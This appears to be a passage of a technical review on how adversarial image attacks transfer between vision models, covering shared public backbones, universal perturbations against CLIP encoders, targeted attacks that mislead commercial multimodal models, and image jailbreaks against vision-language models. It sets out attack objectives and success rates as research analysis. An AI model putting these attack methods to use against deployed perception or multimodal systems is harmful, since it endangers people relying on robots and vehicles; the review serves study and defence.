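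The attacker may not want every task to fail, however. If all of a vehicle's outputs become nonsense, its software has a good chance of detecting the fault and stopping the vehicle, but a vehicle that has lost only its pedestrian detection might keep driving. In the two-feature example, moving along the first axis did not change the third head's score. The small DINOv2 model has 384 features per token, so many directions affect one head but not another, although the attacker needs to know the heads to find them. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents a method for degrading chosen tasks while preserving the rest.

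Two tasks can also fail together and still give different wrong answers. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) studied eleven models of driving scenes, six for detecting objects and five for outlining them. Each model had its own backbone, but several of the backbones had the same architecture. With a budget of 16/255, an attack computed on a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced that detector's precision score from 30.2 to 0.18. The same altered images reduced the score of an outlining model with a ResNet-50 backbone from 19.8 to 1.5, but reduced the score of one with a transformer backbone only from 21.0 to 9.4.

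Both ResNet-50 models failed almost completely, but in different ways. The detector reported far more objects than the outlining model did, especially riders and motorcycles. Chen and colleagues use such disagreements to detect attacks. Joint failure across tasks is therefore a problem even when the models don't share weights, but a vehicle that compares their outputs may get some warning.

### From one encoder to a related one

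Once a developer has fine-tuned a backbone, an altered image no longer displaces its features exactly as it does in the original. Lu and colleagues give a condition under which a displacement in the surrogate's features must still cause one in the target's. Write s(x) for the surrogate's features and t(x) for the target's. They assume that

t(x) = s(x)A + r(x)

where A is a fixed matrix and r(x) is a residual, the part of the target's features that the matrix doesn't capture. They also assume that the residual changes by at most e when the attacker alters the image. Their Proposition 1 then states that

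‖Δt‖ ≥ σ‖Δs‖ − e

Here ‖Δs‖ and ‖Δt‖ are the lengths of the two displacements, and σ is the smallest singular value of A, which is the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector. For the proof, subtracting the clean features from the altered ones gives Δt = ΔsA + Δr. The first term has length at least σ‖Δs‖, and adding the second can shorten it by at most e.

For example, if σ is 0.4, e is 3 and the attack moves the surrogate's features by 10, the target's features must move by at least 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1. If the attack moves the surrogate's features by only 7, the bound is −0.2, which is useless because every displacement satisfies it. With these values of σ and e, the surrogate's features must move by more than 7.5 before the proposition guarantees any movement in the target's. If the backbones are identical and frozen, σ is 1 and e is 0, so the target's features must move at least as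 far as the surrogate's.

The proof is correct, so the value of the result depends on how large σ and e are for real encoders. Lu and colleagues report neither, but they found that a linear map from the surrogate's features to the target's had an R² of about 0.654, so it explained about 65.4% of the variance in the target's features. The typical size of the unexplained part is therefore about 0.59 times that of the total variation (the square root of 0.346). R² is also an average over many inputs, whereas e has to cover the altered images, which are unusual by design.

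Adversarial examples can transfer poorly even between models that come from the same checkpoint. *Bridging the Task Gap* found that examples computed on models fine-tuned from CLIP had only limited success against the original CLIP.

The proposition's use of A's smallest singular value, σ, is an even weaker point. Suppose A leaves the first of two features unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.01. A surrogate displacement of (10, 0) then stays (10, 0) in the target, while a displacement of (0, 10) becomes (0, 0.1). The proposition has to use 0.01 in both cases because σ is the scaling factor in the direction that A shrinks most. If even one direction has no effect on the target's features, σ is zero.

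Lu and colleagues also found nearly perfect correlations between the best-matching directions of the two feature spaces, and concluded that the encoders share a low-dimensional subspace. This is good evidence that some disturbances carry over, but it doesn't support the bound and may even undermine it. If the encoders share only a few of their many directions, A shrinks displacements along the others to almost nothing, so σ must be close to zero.

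The worst case is less useful to consider than the case where an attack moves the surrogate's features only along shared directions. The relevant factor is then the smallest stretch among those directions, which may be well above zero. One of Lu and colleagues' robot tests fits this interpretation. The task success rate was 61.5% under the full attack, 64% without the part of the loss that mainly controls the size of the displacement, and 70.75% without the part that mainly controls its direction, so removing the direction part weakened the attack more. An attack can also transfer when the bound is zero or negative, because the proposition gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

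A guaranteed displacement of the features does not always cause a wrong action. The proposition concerns only the length of the displacement, and the head with weights (0, 1) gave the same answer after its features had moved by 3. The stages after the head can also absorb an error. Lu and colleagues suggest that on a real robot, smoothing movements over time and mechanical redundancy partly compensate for disturbed decisions. They offer this as one reason their attacks transferred less well in the physical setting than in simulation, but they did not measure the size of the effect.

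## How much transfers between models built on the same public backbone

Lu and colleagues' bound depends on quantities that nobody has reported for real encoders, so only experiments can show how much of an attack survives when a developer builds something new on a public backbone. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Wang, Yao and colleagues attacked image classifiers that developers had made by retraining only the last layers of a public network. They altered an image until its features at one layer of the public network closely matched those of a different image. If the developer had left everything up to that layer unchanged, the classifier received almost the same features for both images and tended to give them the same label. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which computes a universal perturbation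 or patch on a public encoder without any knowledge of the tasks that others will use the encoder for.

### 352 classifiers from 21 backbones

Arakelyan and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale. They took 21 public backbones spanning five architectures, nine self-supervised pretraining methods (which train on images without human labels) and three pretraining datasets. From each backbone they trained classifiers for four tasks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 use tiny everyday photographs in ten and a hundred classes, and the other two tasks use photographs of flowers and of pets. For each task they either trained all the weights or froze the backbone and trained only the head, which had either one layer or three.

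Each backbone has 16 classifiers. Arakelyan and colleagues report 352 classifiers in total, although 21 backbones would give 336. They used each classifier in turn as the target and the others from the same backbone as surrogates. This gives only about 5,000 target-surrogate pairs, so the 20,000 comparisons they report presumably count several attacks on each pair.

Each difference between a surrogate and its target represents something an attacker might not know about a product. The researchers compared each transferred attack with a white-box attack on the same target to estimate how much each gap in knowledge weakens the attack. Not knowing whether the developer had trained all the weights or only the head weakened it most. Not knowing the task had the second-largest effect, and not knowing the number of layers in the head hardly mattered.

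When the target had a frozen backbone, attacks from surrogates came close to white-box attacks. When the developer had fine-tuned all the weights, the same kind of attack was much weaker, and anything else the attacker knew made almost no difference. (Arakelyan and colleagues show the size of this gap only in a chart, without numbers.) The gap is expected because only a frozen backbone gives the attacker the product's exact features.

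The backbone attack did better than almost all the attacks from surrogates, even though it uses less information, needing only the public checkpoint. Arakelyan and colleagues describe it as highly effective even against fully fine-tuned targets. It probably does better because an attack on a surrogate classifier is tailored to that classifier's head, whereas the backbone attack isn't tailored to any head.

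It also changed the target's predicted probabilities more, on average, than a white-box attack did. Such large changes might make adversarial examples easier to detect.

### How to read the success rates

The table gives average success rates for transferred attacks on some of the backbones. Each percentage is the share of all test images that the target got wrong, and each average includes both targets with frozen backbones and targets with fine-tuned ones. I computed the averages in the last two rows from the individual results.

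| Backbone and pretraining method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 51.6% | 65.9% | 30.3% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV (800 epochs) | 50.2% | 67.9% | 27.7% | 45.3% |
| DeiT-Small (a transformer), DINO | 63.4% | 85.1% | 26.6% | 47.3% |
| Average of the five colourisation backbones | 89.0% | 98.5% | 25.4% | 50.0% |
| Average of the other 16 backbones | 54.3% | 74.2% | 30.0% | 46.5% |

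The classifiers built on colourisation backbones, pretrained to predict the colours of grey photographs, may have been guessing before anyone attacked them. They look the most vulnerable on the first two tasks, but their error rates of 89.0% and 98.5% are suspiciously close to the 90% and 99% expected from guessing among ten and a hundred equally common classes. A strong attack on a good classifier should push its error rate above the level of guessing. Three of the five also have exactly the same rate on flowers, 24.91%, which would be a strange coincidence if they had learned the task.

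Arakelyan and colleagues say their training recipe reproduced state-of-the-art results, but they don't report the accuracies on unaltered images needed to check this. Their count includes images that the target model already misclassified, which also inflates the other rows by an unknown but probably smaller amount.

Even with that inflation, attacks on the other 16 backbones succeeded on fewer than half of the flower and pet photographs. Arakelyan and colleagues also note that attacks transfer less well to these specialised tasks. A warehouse robot's task is specialised too, so the success rates for tiny everyday photographs may overstate how often an attack on the robot would succeed.

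Several other features of the study limit how far its results apply to current robots:

- Six of the 21 backbones are versions of AlexNet, a design from 2012, and only two are transformers. The most recent pretraining method is DINO, from 2021, the predecessor of DINOv2.
- All the targets are classifiers. None detects objects, estimates depth or controls a machine.
- The researchers used "standard" attack settings from earlier work and do not state the perturbation budget, which makes their rates hard to compare with those of other studies.
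- Their abstract compares the attacks with "strong black-box methods with sizable budgets". The actual baseline was the Square attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, with only ten queries to the target per image. As the researchers themselves note, attacks of this type usually need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries.

We can therefore learn little from the comparison with black-box attacks. An attacker who can send a product thousands of images might do much better than the baseline, and perhaps better than the backbone attack. The comparison between frozen and fine-tuned targets is more trustworthy because it uses the same attacks and counting method for both.

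### The checkpoint and the training recipe

Arakelyan and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from knowing a model's training details, which a robot maker might keep secret to protect its product. They used a single ResNet-50 backbone pretrained with SwAV and trained classifiers in pairs. Both classifiers in a pair had the same task, the same choice of frozen or trainable weights and the same head. Only the batch size (the number of images per training step) differed, so their final weights differed too. One classifier was the target, and the other was the surrogate of an attacker who knew all the training details but not the target's final weights.

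The backbone attack, which uses only the public checkpoint, transferred at least as well on average as attacks from these closely matched models, though the difference was marginal on flowers and pets. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that knowing the backbone's weights is equivalent to knowing everything else about how the developer trained the model.

Their experiment supports a slightly different conclusion, that the recipe adds little for an attacker who already has the checkpoint. Both classifiers in each pair came from the same checkpoint, so the attacker who knew the recipe also had the benefit of the backbone's weights. The experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do with the recipe but without the checkpoint. That attacker would have to pretrain a new backbone, and the attack would then have to transfer between separately trained networks.

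Keeping its fine-tuning secret gives a robot maker little protection if outsiders can guess which public backbone the product uses.

### Newer encoders

Tests on newer encoders agree with the finding about frozen backbones. Pulfer and colleagues' attack on a frozen DINOv2, for example, ruined a classifier without using its head. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports a similar weakness in detectors of synthetic images that rely on frozen vision transformers. The attacker knows which backbone the detector uses but may be wrong about the rest, including the training data, the data augmentation (random changes to training images), the type of head and the size of the training set. The attack still had a consistently high success rate, and in several of these cases it caused about as many errors as a white-box attack.

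There is less evidence on large encoders whose developers have fine-tuned all the weights. Arakelyan and colleagues found that the backbone attack also works on fully fine-tuned classifiers, but in much smaller networks. It is therefore still uncertain how much full fine-tuning protects a current robot.

### One perturbation against many CLIP encoders

An attacker may know only that a product contains some member of a family of encoders. CLIP is a good example, because many groups have trained their own versions of it with different architectures and data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tried to find one universal perturbation that works on the whole family. With bᵢ for the i-th surrogate encoder, they solved this problem:

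minimise the average of cos(bᵢ(x + δ), bᵢ(x)) over images x and surrogates i, subject to |δⱼ| ≤ 12/255 for every pixel value j

The method applies the idea behind the backbone attack to many images and many encoders at once. Computing gradients through dozens of encoders in every round takes a lot of compute, so the method uses only a few per round. It favours encoders that the current perturbation fools least, but occasionally tries the others.

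Huang and colleagues tested the result on nine encoders that were not among the surrogates, including OpenAI's original CLIP models and one trained with the SigLIP method. They used each encoder as a classifier without fine-tuning, by choosing the class whose written name best matched the image. They define the success rate as the relative fall in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The table shows averages over the nine targets.

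| Number of available surrogates | Average of eight datasets | ImageNet (everyday photographs) | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 72.3% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 89.3% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 88.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 89.4% |

More surrogates helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from one to 16 raised the average by about 21 percentage points, while going from 32 to 64 raised it by only two. The choice of surrogate in each round mattered less. With 16 available, picking them at random gave 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the method that favours the encoders hardest to fool. Perturbations computed on convolutional encoders, the older type that includes ResNet, did poorly against transformers, but those computed on transformers could transfer to convolutional encoders.

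Transfer depends as much on the attack method as on how the models are related. Huang and colleagues also tested AdvCLIP, an earlier universal perturbation computed on a single CLIP encoder, which had an average success rate of about 3% against nine targets. The basic version of their own attack, which also used one encoder, reached 48.4% against the same targets. A low transfer rate in an experiment can therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a safe target.

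They then gave the altered images to four open vision-language models, which combine a CLIP-type image encoder with a language model. The surrogates again excluded the targets' encoders. The success rate is again a relative fall, measured in a standard score for captions and in accuracy for questions. The table shows the results for the perturbation computed with 64 surrogates.

| Target model | Captions for everyday photographs | Questions that need outside knowledge | Questions from blind users about their photographs |
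|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 64.1% | 53.7% | 67.3% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | 29.6% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |

The perturbation did real damage to most of these models, but less than it did to the bare encoders, and the damage varied widely. An attacker who knew which encoder a target used could add that encoder to the surrogates and should do better. The table is closer to a test of partly related encoders than of two robots running the same downloaded encoder.

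### Commercial multimodal models

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a targeted attack on 24 multimodal models, ten of which they class as frontier commercial models. The attacker wants a model that is shown one picture to describe another, such as a market scene. The attack adjusts the first picture until its features in three public CLIP encoders resemble those of the target picture and of a written description of the target.

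Earlier attacks of this kind compared only the features from an encoder's last layer. Nie and colleagues found that features from slightly earlier layers were sometimes more similar to those in other models' encoders, so their attack, O-Attack, uses several late layers. It also adds random disturbances to the surrogates during optimisation and penalises solutions that work much better on one surrogate than on another. These measures are meant to keep the attack from relying on peculiarities of a single encoder.

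To measure success, they asked the target model to caption both the altered picture and the picture the attacker wanted it to see. A language model then rated the similarity of the two captions, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success. With a budget of 16/255, O-Attack succeeded in 77.1% of cases on average across the ten commercial models and in 81.7% across the other 14. The lowest rate was 49.2%, for Seed 2.0, and the highest was 95.5%, for LLaVA v1.6, which uses a CLIP encoder. The table shows how the rate depends on the budget for six of the commercial models.

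| Perturbation budget | GPT 5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 52% | 40% | 53% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 64% | 63% | 67% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 81.4% |

The rates for individual models at the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests that Nie and colleagues used 100 images there instead of the 1,000 in their main test. Each model's rate probably has a random error of several percentage points, but the upward trend is much larger.

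The altered images also caused errors on other tasks. When six commercial models answered questions about them, average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. More reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort, perhaps because the model was reasoning from features that were already wrong.

Attacks have improved quickly. M-Attack, an earlier method that used the same three surrogates, succeeded in 36.2% of cases on the ten commercial models, less than half O-Attack's rate. AnyAttack, another earlier method, succeeded in 2.1%.

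These results show that an attacker can do a lot without knowing a target's encoder, but they can't show how much of the transfer comes from shared weights, because outsiders do not know what is inside the proprietary models. Some may contain a descendant of a public encoder, while others may have learned similar features independently. The attack also needs direct access to the image file and about four minutes of computation per picture on a single graphics card, so it is far from an attack on a moving machine's live camera.

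### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimised images to jailbreak models, which means getting them to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. They used more than 40 open vision-language models, some of which they had trained for the study. The images worked on the models they were optimised on, including when one image was optimised on several models at once, but had little or no effect on other models.

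Attacks transferred poorly even between two models with the same vision backbone. This seems at first to contradict the idea that a shared backbone is dangerous.

There were two partial exceptions. Some jailbreaks transferred between models that started from identical weights but had slightly different training data, and some between stages of one model's training. Optimising an image on a larger group of models very similar to the target also improved the results.

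In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose that whether an attack transfers depends on whether it changes the input or a model's internal representations. Two models receive inputs in the same form, so a change to the input can affect both in the same way. But each model has its own internal coordinates, so a change to the representations that harms one model may be meaningless in another.

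For example, suppose two networks always give the same answer to the same image, but the second has its two features and the corresponding weights in its head in the opposite order. An attacker with access to the networks' internals adds (−3, 0) to the features of each. As before, a positive score means yes.

| | Features | Weights of the head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, no attack | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 |
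| Second network, no attack | (1, 2) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| First network, attacked features | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | −2 |
| Second network, attacked features | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) | 4 |

The attack changes the first network's answer but makes the second network's original answer more certain. An altered image would have changed both answers or neither, because the networks compute the same function of the image. In larger networks, the intended direction of the attack and its actual direction in the second network are usually almost perpendicular. If the second network's coordinates are a random rotation of the first's, the cosine similarity between the two directions is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of features. For 4,096 features, that is about 0.016.

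Gupta and colleagues also tested the idea on real models. They built attacks on the internal representations of image classifiers. These worked as well as ordinary attacks on the classifiers they were made for, but didn't transfer to other classifiers. The same happened with language models. For vision-language models, attacks on the inputs did transfer, and attacks on representations could too if the models' internal coordinates were similar enough.

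The backbone attack counts as an input attack in this scheme because the attacker changes only the image's pixels, although the attack uses features to decide how to change them.

Image jailbreaks are harder to classify because they also consist of pixels. After the vision encoder processes an image, a projector converts the resulting features into vectors for the language model. A jailbreak image can produce vectors that correspond to no ordinary picture or word and happen to push one particular language model towards compliance. Another model with the same encoder but a separately trained projector and language model uses different coordinates for these vectors, so the same image need not push it towards compliance. This would explain why a shared vision backbone did not help jailbreaks transfer in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments.

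It also makes their results compatible with those of Nie and colleagues, who wanted the target to misperceive a picture. A model that receives the features of a market scene only has to work normally to describe a market. A jailbreak must also overcome the language model's training to refuse, which requires a much more specific effect on a part of the system that the attacker's surrogate may not share. Nie and colleagues also found recognisable outlines of the intended scene in their perturbations, which fits this account because any model trained on ordinary photographs should interpret such outlines in much the same way.

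To predict whether an attack will transfer, it is therefore more useful to know which parts of the system it depends on than whether it is an input or a representation attack. If an attack causes an error in the shared encoder and the later parts pass it on, two products with the same encoder are likely to fail together. If it depends on the exact response of a separately trained language model, a shared encoder is not enough for it to transfer. By this reasoning, an attack that makes a robot misread a scene should transfer more easily than one that dictates an exact sequence of outputs. However, successive versions of the same robot's software may be similar enough for either kind of attack to transfer.

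## Why attacks transfer between separately trained models, and how often they do

Two robot makers may train their perception networks separately, with different architectures and no common checkpoint. An attacker who has one maker's network then does not know the weights or features of the other's. Attacks can still transfer between such networks, but success rates in experiments range from almost zero to more than 90%.

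### How much of an attack survives the transfer

The attacker can compute gradients only on the surrogate, so a transferred attack moves the image in a direction that raises the surrogate's loss. It works if the same direction also raises the target's loss by enough. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much the target's loss rises after one small step. Write ĝ for the surrogate's gradient with respect to the image and g for the target's. If the budget ε limits the overall size of the change (the ℓ2 norm), the best step on the surrogate is δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖. To a first approximation, this step raises the target's loss by

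δ·g = ε‖g‖ cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients.

The factor ε‖g‖ is the increase in loss that a white-box attacker would get by using the target's own gradient, and the cosine is the fraction of that increase that the transferred attack produces. If the white-box increase is 4 and the cosine is 0.3, the transferred attack raises the target's loss by 1.2.

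A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the two gradients are closer to perpendicular than to parallel. But 0.3 is far larger than chance would produce. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and with that many dimensions the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. A random change of the same size would therefore move the loss by only about 0.01.

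A rise of 1.2 changes the label only if the image was close enough to the target's decision boundary. The transferred attack succeeds if a rise of 1 is enough to flip the label, but fails if it takes a rise of 2, even though the white-box attack still works. The attacker can make up for poor alignment with a larger budget. At a cosine of 0.3, matching the white-box rise takes about 3.3 times the budget, as long as the approximation holds for a perturbation that large.

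When the budget limits the change to each pixel value, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. The attacker moves each value by ε, which raises the target's loss where the two models' gradients have the same sign and lowers it where they have opposite signs. If the signs agree on values that make up 65% of the sum of all the |gᵢ| and disagree on the other 35%, the transferred attack keeps 65% − 35% = 30% of the white-box rise in loss.

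The formula describes a single small step, but real attacks take many. Demontis and colleagues point out that a transferred attack sometimes beats a white-box one, which the formula rules out because a cosine can't exceed 1. A surrogate with a smoother loss can lead the attacker past a poor local peak where a direct attack on the target would get stuck.

### Why separate networks have similar gradients

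Demontis and colleagues tested whether gradient alignment predicts transfer on images of handwritten eights and nines. They trained the target models on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, using several kinds of linear and nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks. The more closely two models' gradients aligned, the closer the transferred attack came to causing as many errors as the white-box attack. The same relationship held for detectors of malicious Android apps.

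Within each type of model, surrogates with stronger regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training, produced attacks that transferred better. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to a more stable loss. If a model's loss changes a lot when its training images change, an attack that exploits a peak in that loss may fail on another model that lacks the same peak. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data gave similar results, so the attacker didn't need the target's data or much of their own.

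These models were very simple by the standards of current perception networks. The neural networks for the digits had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The result also doesn't explain why two separately trained networks should have similar gradients.

One possible explanation for transfer is that training leads different networks to similar weights. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, a 2024 survey, cites evidence against this for networks trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and suggests that the explanation may hold only for simpler datasets of small images.

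Tramèr and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, studied how many attack directions two networks share. They searched for perpendicular directions that each fooled one network, then checked which of them also fooled a second. For two networks trained on handwritten digits, the attacks that transferred spanned about 25 dimensions. A digit image has 784 pixels, so this is a small part of all possible directions, but it gives an attacker many changes to choose from.

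None of these directions is especially efficient. The squared cosines between a gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so 25 such directions can't all have a cosine above 0.2. If all 25 were equally good, each would, to a first approximation, raise the loss at most a fifth as much as the gradient direction would. An attack can therefore transfer even when its direction is far from the best one for the target model.

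Tramèr and colleagues also measured distances to the decision boundary and found that the boundaries of two models were on average closer to each other than to the images, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Suppose the label flips after a distance of 5 in one network and 6 in the other, in the same direction. An attack that moves the image by 5.5 in that direction fools only the first network, and one that moves it by 7 fools both. This would explain why attacks that barely cross one model's boundary transfer poorly, as they did between full-precision and quantised copies.

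Tramèr and colleagues argue that larger adversarial subspaces are more likely to intersect. But size alone can't explain the overlap they found, because two 25-dimensional subspaces placed at random in 784 dimensions would have no direction in common. Something about the task or the training must align them.

Attacks don't always transfer. Tramèr and colleagues built a modified set of digit images on which attacks failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. This was a counterexample to the hypothesis that attacks must transfer between any two models that are accurate on the same task but easy to fool.

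Separately trained networks may be vulnerable to the same attack because of their training data. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) credits this idea to Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who proposed that images contain "non-robust features" that help predict the label but can be reversed by a small change. Different models trained for the same task can learn to use the same non-robust features.

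A simple example shows how a feature can be both useful and fragile. Suppose photographs of one class contain a faint pattern that shifts 10,000 pixel values by 2 steps each, some up and some down, and photographs of the other class contain the reverse pattern. Each value also varies by about 50 steps for unrelated reasons, so no one would notice the pattern. But if those variations are independent, a network that averages all 10,000 values with the appropriate signs gets a signal of +2 or −2 with a typical error of only 50/√10,000 = 0.5, which is enough to tell the classes apart almost perfectly. An attacker who may change each value by 4 steps can turn +2 into −2, which reverses the answer. If the pattern shifted each value by 20 steps instead, the same attack would only reduce the signal to 16.

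A shared feature of this kind would align the networks' gradients. If two networks' gradients each have a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the faint pattern and otherwise have nothing in common, their cosine similarity with each other is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.3.

The data may contain a very large number of such features, though, and the theory doesn't predict which ones a particular network will learn. Two networks trained on the same photographs could reach the same accuracy using largely different features, and attacks on one would then transfer poorly to the other.

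### Slightly robust surrogates

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) presents evidence that this is roughly what happens with ordinary networks, and describes a type of surrogate that largely avoids the problem.

The surrogates were ResNet50 networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to give the correct answer on the altered images, making it more robust. The surrogates differed in the size of the training attacks, measured by the overall change to the image. In the best cases for convolutional targets, the attack size was only 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image moves each value by less than a tenth of a step on the 255-step scale.

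Springer and colleagues then computed targeted attacks on 1,000 photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows how often the target model gave the wrong label the attacker chose. The first column of results averages the rates for eight convolutional networks. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Size of attacks in the surrogate's training | Eight convolutional targets | ViT | CLIP |
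|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Attacks transferred much more often when the surrogate was slightly robust, especially to targets unlike the surrogate. Attacks on CLIP went from almost never working to working more than a quarter of the time, although CLIP has a different architecture and was not trained on ImageNet's labels.

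To find out why, Springer and colleagues altered one photograph until the surrogate's features for it resembled those of another photograph. They then measured how similar the target's features were for the two photographs. With an ordinary surrogate, the average cosine similarity was 0.284 in a second version of ResNet50 and 0.066 in ViT. With the surrogate trained on attacks of size 0.1, the averages rose to 0.497 and 0.195. Ordinary networks evidently shared few of the relevant features, even when their architectures were closely related. Attacks that transfer between them may rely on a small number of especially vulnerable features.

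The researchers suggest that slightly robust networks learn features that overlap with those of every network tested. Beyond a certain point, making the surrogate more robust made its attacks transfer less well, which also fits the theory of fragile features. A very robust surrogate doesn't rely on fragile features, so an attack computed on it doesn't alter them, but an ordinary target still relies on them.

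The result for CLIP's features is harder to interpret. Springer and colleagues describe feature transfer to CLIP as high, with a similarity of up to 0.613, but the similarity was already 0.529 with the ordinary surrogate, whose targeted attacks worked only 0.4% of the time. CLIP's features may be off-centre, like those of some backbones that Pulfer and colleagues tested. This would inflate the similarity.

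In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) extended the question to targets that are themselves robust. They adversarially trained 36 architectures with a budget of 2/255 and compared them with ordinarily trained versions. To test transfer, they ran untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255 on four small architectures and tried the altered images on eight larger ones, using both ordinarily and adversarially trained versions of the attacked and target models. The table shows the targets' average accuracy under attack, so a lower number means stronger transfer.

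| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarial training protected the targets fairly well against attacks made with ordinary surrogates, but attacks made with other adversarially trained networks reduced the targets' accuracy to 13.16%. Awad and colleagues conclude that a defence that makes each model safer may make a population of models easier to attack, because anyone can use a published robust model as a surrogate.

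The conclusion is plausible, but the adversarially trained networks were less accurate to begin with, which complicates the comparison. Their accuracy on unaltered photographs ranged from 50% to 72%, so even the 48.09% in the table is a fairly small drop for most of them, and the lower accuracy in the first column partly reflects a lower starting point. It is cleaner to compare surrogates attacking the same ordinary targets. The robust surrogates lowered those targets' accuracy by only about six percentage points more than the other surrogates did.

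Awad and colleagues' explanation for their results is that robust networks focus on meaningful parts of an object, such as the head and legs of an ostrich, while ordinary ones rely more on texture. Their evidence is a set of maps showing which pixels influenced a network's output. The maps are suggestive, but the researchers didn't test whether changing those parts of the picture is what makes an attack transfer.

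### What the surrogate and the target need to have in common

A robot maker would benefit from knowing which differences from other models protect its own. Mamede and colleagues studied this with their 60 deepfake detectors, which cover every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of deepfakes. They tried two attacks on all 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors.

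Both attacks were meant to make the detectors accept 2,000 manipulated images as authentic, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. One was a version of AutoAttack, and the other, CW-EOT, combined a Carlini–Wagner attack with expectation over transformation to keep it effective under slight rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time on average against the detectors used to compute them.

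Mamede and colleagues used matched comparisons because model pairs with the same architecture may differ from other pairs in more than architecture. To isolate the effect of architecture, for example, they held the pretraining and deepfake data of both the surrogate and the target fixed within each group of pairs. They then compared the attack success rates of same-architecture and different-architecture pairs in each group and averaged the differences over all the groups. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate, with 95% confidence intervals.

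| Property shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Same kind of pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Same deepfake training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Same broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

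Anything two detectors shared made an attack more likely to transfer between them, but which shared factor mattered most depended on the attack. A shared architecture mattered most under AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered most under CW-EOT. These rankings held when the researchers left out any one architecture or any one set of training data. A maker that trained an unusual architecture on the same public images as everyone else would therefore be better protected against AutoAttack than against CW-EOT.

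Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared architecture may give two detectors similarly shaped decision boundaries, and that shared data may lead them to rely on the same fragile cues. This would fit both the geometric and the feature-based explanations. They did not measure gradients or features, so their suggestion remains a conjecture.

Mamede and colleagues label the architecture row "backbone", by which they mean the same design, not the same weights. The 22.34 points are therefore not an estimate of what happens when two products use the same downloaded encoder.

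They may still include some of that effect. Mamede and colleagues pretrained each architecture on face recognition once and used the resulting weights for all five of its detectors. The detectors pretrained on everyday photographs presumably also started from one set of weights per architecture. Two detectors with the same architecture and the same kind of pretraining thus came from the same checkpoint, and the table doesn't separate them from pairs that shared only the architecture.

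The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much a shared architecture helps attacks transfer. When the pretraining differed, AutoAttack transferred only 2% of the time in one direction and 3% in the other. One in six of these pairs had the same architecture. Even if those pairs accounted for every success, their average success rate was at most about 18%, allowing for rounding, so a shared architecture added at most about 18 points. Across all 90 matched comparisons, it added an average of 22.34 points. It must therefore have added at least about 28 points on average in the 40 comparisons where the detectors also had the same kind of pretraining. This fits the evidence that shared weights make attacks transfer better, although the design can't distinguish the effect of shared weights from a combined effect of architecture and pretraining data.

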